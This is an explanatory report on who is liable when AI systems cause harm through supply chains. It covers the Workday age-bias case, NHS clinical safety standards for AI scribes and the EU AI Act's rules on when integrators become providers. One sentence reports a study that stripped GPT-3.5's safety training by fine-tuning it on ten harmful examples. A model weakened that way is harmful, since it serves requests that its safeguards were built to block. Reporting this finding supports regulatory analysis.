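On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide "collective" of older applicants, which more than 15,000 people have chosen to join. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against Workday. The applicants have since asked to represent much larger classes of people alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

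Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the collective. The members would then have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that each employer's recruiters decided whom to reject, so a court would have to consider every job separately. It also says "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Lin has not ruled on these arguments.

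### Closeness and delegation

Lawson and Lin used different tests for when a supplier shares its customer's legal position. Lawson looked mainly at how closely the companies had worked with the state, and Lin at what job the employers had handed over.

FAST and Workday are nearly opposites under these tests. FAST's employees worked in the agency's offices, but the agency wrote the rules they coded. Under Lin's reasoning, FAST might therefore have escaped liability, because its software could be seen as a sophisticated spreadsheet. Workday can supply an employer without sending staff to the employer's offices, but its software may make judgements about applicants that the employer never made. A vendor whose own engineers configure a learned scoring system inside a public agency could be liable under both tests.

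### What the injured people had to prove

| | Michigan | Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what the software did | The agency's case files | Workday's and the employers' systems |
| Settings | One set of logic trees for the whole state | Each employer's own choices |
| What claimants had to show | Unfair procedure, involvement of the state, and causation | That a feature scored them and put their group at a disadvantage, and that Workday was the employer's agent |
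| Main gap in the evidence | Who had actually received notices | Applicants' ages, and who was scored |

MiDAS logged each stage of a case in the agency's case files, with the name of the employee who had moved it forward or the word "batch" if the software had done so. In Mendyk's case, the log showed "batch" beside the final stages, which had passed within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Yet FAST and CSG called automated decisions a "myth" and said that agency staff had decided most of the claimants' cases, and an agency witness who had reviewed Mendyk's file agreed that an examiner had decided hers.

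An applicant rejected through Workday has a harder task because she usually cannot tell whether the employer had switched on one of the disputed features, what score she received or whether a recruiter looked at it. According to Workday, the applicants' sworn statements cover 112 employers that had enabled such a feature and nearly 500 that had not.

Workday also uses those numbers to suggest that the features made no difference, since applicants report either a rejection or no reply from both groups of employers. This is weak evidence because most applications fail anyway. Suppose employers without the features interview 6% of older applicants, and otherwise similar employers with the features interview 4%. The features would have cut older applicants' chances of an interview by a third. But 94 out of 100 would fail at the first group and 96 out of 100 at the second, so individual stories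 from the two groups would sound the same.

To detect that difference, the applicants need interview rates for older and younger people. Their expert did not analyse age because, Workday says, the data the applicants obtained does not include it. An analyst could estimate ages from graduation dates on résumés, but Workday would no doubt challenge the estimates. The Michigan claimants did not need to compare groups of people, because they objected to an unfair procedure. They could show that a questionnaire was misleading from its wording.

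The same difference could help the applicants obtain a class action where the Michigan claimants failed. Lawson refused to allow one, even though a single agency had applied a single set of rules, because fair notice depended on what each person had received. Whether a scoring model favours younger applicants is closer to being the same question for everyone, at least where employers used the model in similar ways. But hundreds of employers are involved, and Workday says they configured the software differently.

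### Measuring bias in a chain of suppliers

Workday's customers are also part of a wider problem that Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) examine in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They argue that bias can arise from how components work together, even if each seems fair when its supplier tests it alone. They reviewed research and three sets of regulations on AI in hiring but did not test any systems.

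For example, one company may supply a parser that reads résumés, and another a model that ranks applicants. The parser leaves a date blank when it cannot read an old-fashioned layout, and the ranking model treats a blank as no experience. If older applicants use that layout more often, they will tend to rank lower. The first company can truthfully say that its parser does not invent dates, and the second that its model ranks correctly on the data it receives.

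An employer's settings can also determine whether bias appears in an audit. American regulators use a rough guide called the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate suggests a harmful effect if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Suppose one employer sets a low passing score, and 50% of men and 42% of women pass. The women's rate is 84% of the men's, which satisfies the rule. A second employer uses the same model with a higher passing score, and 10% of men and 7% of women pass, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. The supplier could show an auditor the first employer's result, and the second employer might not notice its own problem unless it ran its own test.

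Sharma and Molamohammadi find that employers are legally responsible for tools they cannot inspect, while vendors control the tools but cannot see how they perform at each employer. New York City's Local Law 144 puts employers in this position. It requires them to publish annual bias audits but places no duty on vendors, which can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Researchers found that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have had a tool it covered.

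They also claim that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. That seems right of a party acting alone, but the parties could give their data to a shared auditor, and a court can order them to give it to each side's experts. Neither approach can supply data that was never collected, such as applicants' ages in the Workday case.

Some lawmakers are keeping employers responsible in the meantime. According to Mills, a Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law prevents an employer from blaming its vendor's software, but does not by itself help the employer find out what is wrong with the software.

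### "The customer chooses the criteria"

FAST, CSG and Workday have all made some version of this reply, and it is the strongest one a supplier has. An agency knows its own law, and an employer knows what a job requires. A supplier with thousands of customers cannot second-guess every choice they make. If courts expect it to, the supplier may refuse to let customers make any choices.

One test of the reply is whether another competent supplier, given the same criteria, would have produced the same results. Any contractor that faithfully coded "no answer within 14 days means fraud" would have produced the same accusations, so the reply works fairly well for FAST's part in that rule. It works less well for FAST's promises about legal compliance, or for its decision to keep maintaining the system after state auditors had criticised it. It hardly works at all for CSG's part in income spreading,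 because CSG had recommended the method to an agency that was paying for its expertise.

Two suppliers of hiring software would probably rank the same 500 applicants differently for the same job posting, because their models learned from different data. Workday's court filing supports this. Workday argued that the applicants' claims are too varied for a single case because two different companies had built the three features and trained them on different data. If the features behave differently as a result, applicants' results depend partly on choices that no employer made.

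Employers still decide whether to use a feature, and Workday says that recruiters make the final decision. How much this matters depends on how recruiters use the rankings. If a recruiter with 500 applications reads only the 50 that the software ranks highest, the software has in effect rejected the other 450. If she regularly reads applications from further down and interviews some of those people, Workday's argument is much stronger. Records of which applications recruiters opened, if they exist, would help show how each employer used the rankings.

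A supplier worried about liability might give customers more settings so that it can say they chose everything. An employer could then decide how much weight to give "career continuity" without knowing that a higher weight lowers the scores of women who took time off to raise children. Only the supplier would be in a good position to know about that effect.

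## English hospitals: one safety case from the manufacturer, one from the user

In England's National Health Service (NHS), the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of clinical software, which are supposed to write down how a product could harm patients before a hospital uses it. A second standard, DCB0160, applies to the hospitals and other organisations that deploy the software. They then make their own assessment, because the same product can be safe in one clinic and dangerous in another. Both standards are older than generative AI, but they also cover AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes.

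### What each side produces

The manufacturer and the hospital each need a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, who is responsible for a hazard log and a safety case. The hazard log lists the ways the software could contribute to harm, the risk score for each, and the measures that reduce the risk. The safety case is the argument, based on this evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

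A manufacturer can give the same safety case to every customer. Each hospital has to write its own, even if the hospital across the city has already assessed the same product, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. A hospital can ask for the manufacturer's documents and should receive them, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* (NHS England is the service's national body.)

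The hospital's safety officer can then look for risks that the manufacturer has left for the hospital to control. If the manufacturer assumes that a clinician will read every note before signing it, the safety officer has to find out whether the hospital's clinicians have time to do that.

Both sides have to keep their documents up to date. The manufacturer reassesses its product after changing it or learning of an incident. The hospital reassesses the software when it is updated or taken out of use.

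### A missing penicillin allergy

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a surgeon about her knee and mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell. The AI scribe drafts a letter that covers the knee and the planned operation but leaves out the allergy. The surgeon, who is running 40 minutes late, approves it. Weeks later, a ward doctor relies on the letter and prescribes flucloxacillin, a type of penicillin.

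Both safety officers should have foreseen this. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health*, now in its third version, lists missing critical information among the hazards. Suppose both officers rate severity and likelihood on five-point scales and use the same grid to combine them into a risk score from 1 to 5. Their entries might look like this:

| | Manufacturer's hazard log | Hospital's hazard log |
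|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The note omits a drug allergy that the patient mentioned | A letter that other staff rely on omits the allergy |
| Causes | Unclear sound, or a model that treats a passing remark as unimportant | The same, plus a hurried review or a badly placed microphone |
| Severity | Major: one patient could die | Major |
| Likelihood and risk before controls | High; risk 4 | Medium; risk 3 |
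| Controls | A compulsory "Allergies" heading, and a check for drug reactions that are in the transcript but not the note | The clinician confirms the patient's allergies in the hospital's record system, which copies them into the letter; staff training; a weekly audit |
| Likelihood and risk after controls | Medium; risk 3 | Very low; risk 2 |

The hospital starts from the risk that remains after the manufacturer's controls. Severity stays the same, because an allergic reaction is just as dangerous when it is rare. On this grid, the score would still be 3 if the hospital reduced the likelihood only to "low".

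The hospital's safety officer can check the likelihood with arithmetic. Suppose the scribe records 5,000 consultations a week, patients mention a drug allergy in 200 of them, and the scribe leaves out 2% of those. That makes four faulty drafts a week. If clinicians notice three, one faulty letter goes out every week. If confirming allergies in the record system prevents 19 in 20 of the remaining errors, one gets through about every 20 weeks. Most of these patients will come to no harm, because nobody will prescribe the drug or a nurse will ask about allergies first.

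The hospital's main control works partly because it doesn't depend on the scribe. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports experts' concern that some products discard sound that the software classifies as inessential, then transcribe the rest. If the patient's remark is discarded at that stage, the manufacturer's check won't find it, because the check searches the transcript.

If staff audit the letters by comparing 50 random recordings a week with them, they have a 1% chance of finding the week's one faulty letter. If they choose the 50 from the 200 consultations in which an allergy came up, the chance rises to 25%. They could find many of these consultations by looking for patients with an allergy already on record. NHS England tells hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, but hospitals can only compare recordings with letters if somebody has kept the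 recordings.

The manufacturer and the hospital also have to use the terms in their logs in the same way. NHS England's template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", and Safehand, which runs courses on the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2026) that people interpret these columns very differently. If the manufacturer's initial score already allows for the compulsory heading and the hospital doesn't realise this, the hospital may count the heading twice and underestimate the risk.

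### The integrator changes the template

Family doctors complain that the hospital's letters are too long, so the hospital asks an integrator to shorten them. The integrator writes a new template with three headings, "Diagnosis", "Plan" and "Actions for GP". The template omits the "Allergies" heading and the place where the record system inserted the confirmed allergy list, so this one edit removes a control from each safety case.

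The hospital must reopen its safety case, because it has changed how it uses the product. Whether the manufacturer must do so too depends on what its own case assumed:

| Change | Hospital's safety case | Manufacturer's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator reorders headings, within limits the manufacturer has tested | Reopen, though a short review may be enough | No change |
| The integrator removes the "Allergies" heading, which the manufacturer assumed would stay | Reopen | Reopen, because other customers could do the same |
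| The integrator rewrites the instructions that the scribe's language model receives | Reopen | The altered product needs its own case, from the manufacturer or the integrator |
| The manufacturer moves to a new version of the language model | Reopen | Reopen |

The standards have no separate role for an integrator, so the contract should specify who produces the safety case in the third row. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has explicit rules on when an integrator takes over the provider's duties. The manufacturer could also prevent the problem by locking the heading so that customers can't delete it.

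A hospital's safety officer may not hear about such a change. Many scribes let users customise templates or type their own instructions, so a single consultant could remove the heading. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders written jointly with the medicines regulator, tells boards to have a process for reviewing changes in what a product does. It also says contracts should let them manage risks "at AI model update milestones". A hospital could extend the same process to templates by requiring the safety officer's approval before anyone removes a heading.

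### When a scribe is a medical device

The two standards apply whether or not a scribe is legally a medical device. This has mattered more since 29 July 2026, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that many scribes are not. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the device rules don't cover a scribe meant only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review, but they do cover one that suggests diagnoses.

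Whether a product counts as a medical device can depend on what the manufacturer says about it. The MHRA describes two scribes that work identically, one sold as an administrative tool and the other advertised as guiding diagnosis. Only the second is a device. An integrator would probably turn an administrative scribe into a device by adding a heading for suggested diagnoses and offering it as a feature.

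The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that scribes do more than record, because they also select what is important enough to include. It warns that responsibility for omissions will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. By contrast, *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the trade association techUK, welcomes the clarity.

The physicians are right about how scribes work. The allergy disappeared because the model classified it as unimportant, and the woman would be in the same danger however the company advertised its product. But suppliers previously needed only Class I status, the lowest, to join NHS England's scribe list. Only devices in Class IIa or above need certification by an outside body, so most scribes probably never had an independent check to lose. The more serious loss is the manufacturer's legal duty to monitor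 a device after selling it.

Hospitals also get some confusing advice. NHS England updated its scribe guidance on the same day to match the MHRA's, but left in a passage saying that a product using generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device".

### How often the safety cases exist

Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025. Those that answered reported 14,747 deployments of digital products, counting a product once for each organisation using it. Among deployments with usable data, 17.3% had both safety cases, 8.7% had only the manufacturer's, 4.6% had only the hospital's, and 70.1% had neither. The figures total slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. In a typical hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals), about a quarter of products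 had both.

The figures cover digital products of every kind, so the rate for AI scribes could be better or worse. They also reflect what hospitals could document, and some manufacturers may have written safety cases that their customers never requested or filed. One organisation replied that it did not ask for DCB0129 documents when buying, since suppliers "should provide this by default", and that it did not record them. A hospital in this position cannot base its own safety case on the manufacturer's, even if the manufacturer's is well made.

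Some of the gap involves old software. A council of NHS safety officers has argued that systems with years of trouble-free use probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues answer that digital faults can stay hidden for a long time. An error in QRISK2, a calculator family doctors use to estimate heart disease risk, went undiscovered from 2009 to 2016 and affected more than 260,000 people. The organisations also disagreed about what counts as health software. One trust counted three products and another 1,115, which suggests that some left out products the standards cover.

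Oskrochi is a paid clinical safety officer, so he has an interest in hospitals taking these documents more seriously. But the study may make the hospitals look better than they are, because it counted safety cases without judging their quality. Oskrochi and his co-authors know of some that were lightly edited templates or copies from another organisation. They say safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, which is very little for someone who may have to tell senior managers to delay a launch. Full compliance is possible, since 13 organisations reported it, but the largest trust among them had only 50 products.

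Scribe suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's list, and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete, so the list does not fill the gap. NHS England also allows pilots of up to four months, but these must still meet the requirements.

An AI scribe that a clinician installs on her own phone may have no hospital safety case. NHS England warns that some staff bypass their employer's approval process, and its guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, tells clinicians to check whether their employer has approved a product. If an unapproved scribe leaves out an allergy, the hospital may not know there is a recording to examine or a manufacturer to warn.

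### The law and the review

Health bodies have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although Oskrochi and colleagues and official advice to hospitals call them legal requirements. The current versions are 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, both published in 2018. Since July 2025, the law has allowed standards that health bodies "must comply" with, and since February 2026 such a duty can extend to IT suppliers. The stronger duty will apply only when NHS England issues revised standards that use these powers.

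NHS England held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025 and a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The focus groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory, with stricter requirements for riskier products and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards. They found that the current text lacks rules on AI, on interactions between complex systems and on work shared across organisations, which are the main difficulties in the template example.

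The consultation did not change either standard. NHS England said it would analyse the responses and publish a report on its proposed approach, and that some changes would take longer than others. Oskrochi and colleagues want an outside body to enforce compliance, a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety cases, and a way for hospitals to warn one another quickly about faults. The database would probably be the cheapest of these, and hundreds of hospitals would at least no longer have to request the same document separately.

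### The NHS Federated Data Platform

The NHS Federated Data Platform involves more parties than the two standards name. It connects hospitals' existing systems so staff can manage waiting lists, schedule operations and plan discharges. It is mainly a data platform, though NHS England describes it as a foundation for future AI tools. In November 2023 NHS England awarded the contract, worth £330 million over up to seven years, to a group led by Palantir. NHS England's *Contract explainer* names the other members as Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS.

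Several parties configure the platform, which runs on Palantir's Foundry software. NHS England sets the limits on the platform's use, manages its security and owns the shared data model, which defines terms such as "patient". Each trust has a separate copy of the platform, called an instance, and decides which applications to use and what data to put in. A trust can also extend the data model and build its own applications. According to NHS England's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, NHS staff develop and maintain many of the national applications, and other suppliers can offer theirs through an exchange.

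Suppose a hospital postpones a woman's hip operation because the surgeon is ill. Its record system marks the operation as "cancelled", and an engineer maps this to a field with the same name in the shared data model. But in the waiting-list application, "cancelled" means that the patient no longer needs surgery, so the application suggests removing her from the list. A clerk with 80 suggestions to clear accepts it.

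Whoever built the application should have explained what "cancelled" means in a DCB0129 safety case. The hospital should have tested the mapping for its DCB0160 case. If NHS England's staff built the application, NHS England is acting as the manufacturer. A trust that builds its own application needs to cover both roles. One trust, RDaSH, already has a single risk management system that covers both standards. Palantir would still need to supply evidence about Foundry, which every application depends on.

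The main published assurance document, NHS England's *Overarching data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, lists 12 risks, mostly about the misuse, loss or exposure of personal data. Two of them, a breakdown that delays care and poor-quality data that causes errors, are closer to patient safety. Each application also has its own data protection assessment. Such an assessment can establish that a clerk was entitled to see a patient's record without covering what happens if the record wrongly says the patient needs no operation.

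The FAQs do not mention DCB0129 or DCB0160. Safety cases for the platform may still exist, since there is no public register where they would appear. But patients and outside experts can read about how the NHS protects the data much more easily than about how it prevents the waiting-list error.

Trusts control who can enter their own instances, and the platform logs all access. Palantir may process data only on the NHS's instructions and may not use it for its own purposes, such as training an AI model. The NHS can take over the service in an extreme event. Hospitals also keep their original record systems, so a trust could stop using a faulty application without losing its patients' records.

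In 2026, NHS England agreed to broaden access to national patient data by creating an administrative role that would let outside contractors see identifiable records before software replaces the names with codes. Horton (2026), in *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns*, attributes this to internal documents first reported by the Financial Times. According to Digital Health's *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data* (2026), the role covers Palantir's staff and replaces case-by-case approval. Some people inside the NHS worried about public trust and data security, while the NHS and Palantir said strict controls remained.

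Broad access would help an engineer trace an error like the "cancelled" one, because she could follow a real patient's record from one system to the next. The published reports focus on what contractors can read. A clinical safety officer would also need to know whether the new role lets contractors change how the store processes data, because one wrong mapping could affect information from many hospitals.

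## The European Union's AI Act: when an integrator or customer becomes the provider

England's clinical safety standards have no separate role for an integrator that changes a hospital's software. The European Union's AI Act has none either, but under its Article 25 an integrator or customer can take over the duties of the company that first supplied an AI system. A bank could take on these duties by putting its own name on a product or having an engineer change how it works.

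The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, follows the pattern of European product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most others. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and software for sorting job applications. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, also lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan. The Act does not cover purely military systems, so it would not apply to a European army's use of Maven.

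### The roles and their duties

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A company can therefore be a provider without writing any code. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. These definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The Act's term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and a few similar parties, but being able to change or stop a running system does not make an engineer an operator.

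Reed and colleagues find this vocabulary unhelpful. They think the firms between the developer and the user need their own name, because those firms adapt the AI for a specific use.

The main duties for a high-risk system fall on the provider and the deployer as follows:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, tests the system, writes its documentation and instructions, and assesses whether it meets the Act's requirements | Prepares to follow the instructions; a bank that scores people's credit also assesses the effect on their fundamental rights |
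| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging, and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collects and reviews evidence of how the system performs in use | Watches the system, and suspends it and raises the alarm if it may be dangerous |
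| Serious incidents | Reports to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Immediately tells the provider, then the authorities |

Banks can meet some of these duties through controls that financial law already requires. The definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a lending system that illegally disadvantaged disabled people could trigger a report even if it injured no one.

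Since August 2025, separate rules have applied to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT. A model's provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25 follows the same timetable.

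The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

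A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. One sale is enough, so a vendor that lawfully supplies a scoring system to a single bank by 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design to other banks without meeting the new requirements. A private bank therefore has a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, because an engineer who redesigns the system in 2028 could end its exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

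### Three ways to become the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things, which activeMind.legal's *Article 25* sets out in the Act's own wording:

1. It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
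3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The rule about names allows for contracts that assign the duties differently. A bank could put its logo on a vendor's product and agree that the vendor will keep testing and documenting it. The text does not make clear whether a regulator would accept such a contract or whether it would only let the bank recover its losses from the vendor.

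A modification is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment. It must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or change the purpose that the provider assessed. Suppose a vendor has tested its scoring system with approval thresholds from 550 to 650. A bank that raises its threshold from 600 to 620 has not substantially modified the system, but a bank that raises it to 700 may have. The vendor's list of planned changes therefore partly determines when a customer takes over the vendor's duties, and a vendor that wants fewer duties could keep the list short.

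The Commission may clarify this test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

A system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* for comment. According to datalawgy's summary, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents its product as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses intends those uses too. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote the same uses. If a vendor's website shows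 its office assistant assessing a mortgage application, the vendor is probably already the provider of a high-risk system, and a bank that copies the example has not changed the intended purpose.

### What the first provider still owes

When another party takes over in any of these ways, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must still cooperate with its successor. The Act already required this in general terms, and the Omnibus added details. Where relevant, the first provider has to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

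The amendment also made a failure to cooperate punishable by the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (Smaller companies pay the lower of the two.)

The first provider has no duty to cooperate if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This is fair to the maker of a meeting-notes tool that was never meant for lending. But a bank that used the tool for lending despite the restriction would have all the provider's duties and no right under this rule to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

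The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplied items. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that lawmakers wanted to extend the duties to developers of general-purpose models.

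Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the model away. Read literally, the rule means that a bank building a scoring agent on a freely downloaded model needs a written agreement with a developer that may not know the bank is using its model.

### When changing a model creates a new provider

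A company that retrains a general-purpose model can also become the provider of the modified model, with the separate duties that apply to models. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission limited this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or large-scale risks. Its rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations for the most powerful models and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties, such as documenting the data it added, cover only the modification.

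Few customers will come close to the threshold. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model by training it further on 200,000 of the bank's old loan files. The model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each file has about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), and the bank goes through the files three times. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, so the fine-tuning takes about 7 × 10^20 calculations. If the developer used 10^25 calculations to train the original model, the threshold is more than 4,000 times the bank's total.

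The amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. An engineer could also completely change what a system does through configuration alone, without approaching the Commission's threshold. Responsibility for such changes therefore falls mostly under the rules for AI systems.

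### A bank's credit-scoring agent

In a hypothetical case, a Portuguese bank wants an agent to assess personal loan applications. The agent will read bank statements and payslips, ask for missing documents and give a loan officer a score from 0 to 1,000. The bank buys access to a general-purpose model and hires an integrator, which brings in an engineer from a subcontractor to configure the agent. Staff and customers see only the bank's name.

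The bank is the provider from the first day, even without Article 25, because it had the system developed and put it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer. The company that trained the model remains the model's provider. The integrator is a supplier, and the bank needs a written agreement with it.

Changing one fact at a time gives the following results once the high-risk rules apply:

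| Name on the agent | What changes | Provider of the scoring system | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's | Nothing | The bank | It had the agent developed and uses it under its own name |
| The bank's | The engineer fine-tunes the model before launch | The bank | The bank still had the agent developed, whoever trained part of it |
| The bank's | The bank later uses the agent to screen job applicants | The bank | It is already the provider, but must assess the agent again for the new purpose |
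| The integrator's | Nothing | The integrator | It supplied the agent under its own brand, and the bank only deploys it |
| The integrator's | The bank replaces the brand with its own | The bank, unless a contract effectively leaves the duties with the integrator | New name |
| The integrator's | The bank fine-tunes the model after launch, in a way the integrator did not plan | The bank, if the change affects compliance | Substantial modification |
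| The integrator's, sold only for loans to companies | The bank starts using it for personal loans | The bank | Changed purpose |

The change of purpose in the last row could happen almost by accident. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk only when it concerns natural persons, so an agent that scores companies falls outside that category. But a self-employed plumber who applies for a business loan is a natural person. If the bank routinely uses the agent to score such applicants, it may have become the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed the software.

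The provider's identity can also determine who investigates. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole authority over many systems developed by the same corporate group as the underlying model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep its data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. If OpenAI's majority-owned Deployment Company sold a hiring tool built on OpenAI's models under its own name, the AI Office would probably supervise it, while a national authority would supervise an identical tool from an independent integrator. National financial supervisors keep authority over most systems that banks provide.

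### The engineer without a role

Suppose instead that the agent carries the integrator's brand, and the subcontractor's engineer stays at the bank after launch. Loan officers complain that the agent spends too long checking irregular income. A manager at the bank asks the engineer to fix this, and the engineer adds an instruction to count only income that arrives each month from an employer. A translator who lives on freelance fees and a disability pension now scores 480 instead of 640, and the bank refuses her a car loan.

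The line may well be a substantial modification, because the integrator did not plan for it and it makes the scores less accurate and possibly discriminatory. But Article 25 does not specify who "makes" a modification when a manager at one company requests it, an engineer from another writes it, and a third company supplies the system.

If the change counts as the integrator's, because the engineer works under its contract, the integrator is still the provider and should have reassessed the agent before anyone used the new line. If the change counts as the bank's, the bank became the provider when the engineer saved the file, and probably didn't notice. The subcontractor could also qualify as the provider, since Article 25 applies to any "other third-party". The subcontractor would then be responsible for a system that it has no documents for and cannot switch off. A court would most likely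 look at who directed and approved the work, so the answer may depend on whether the manager made the request in writing or only in conversation.

The three companies would need to know quickly which of them is the provider. When the translator complains of disability discrimination, the bank tells the integrator, as a deployer should. The integrator replies that the bank has modified the agent and is now the provider. The bank and the integrator then each have a reason to wait for the other to report the incident, while the 15 days allowed for reporting it run out.

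The Act comes closest to covering such an engineer in its rule on AI literacy. Providers and deployers have to consider how much their own employees know about AI, and the same goes for outsiders who run or use it for them. Before the Omnibus weakened this rule, companies had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Now they only have to support its development.

The new fines may not apply to the engineer's employer either, because they cover "providers and operators", and a subcontractor that supplies only an engineer's time seems to be neither. The bank and the integrator can reduce the uncertainty by listing the changes she may make, naming one person to approve any others, and recording who asked for each change.

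### Claims for defective products

A fine under the AI Act would not compensate the translator. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products, even if they cannot prove that anyone was careless. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and each member state has to pass its own law to put it into effect.

But the Directive would not help the translator. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not qualify by themselves, so she would have to rely on discrimination, consumer or data protection law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

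The Directive would be much more useful to someone like the English patient whose penicillin allergy an AI scribe left out. Suppose the same thing happened in Lyon with a scribe sold in 2027, and the patient spent a week in intensive care. The patient could claim against the scribe's manufacturer, because software now clearly counts as a product, including software a hospital uses over the internet.

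She might also have a claim against the company that made the language model inside the scribe. A component's maker is liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. The maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product, for example because the scribe manufacturer's software discarded her remark before the model received it.

The integrator that removed the "Allergies" heading could also be liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as a manufacturer. The integrator would avoid liability if it proved that the defect was related to a part of the scribe it had not changed. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies must divide the cost among themselves. No contract can limit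 what they owe her, but liability caps like those in American AI vendors' standard terms may still affect what the companies can recover from one another.

A court decides whether a product is defective by asking what safety people are entitled to expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court must consider foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its own later updates.

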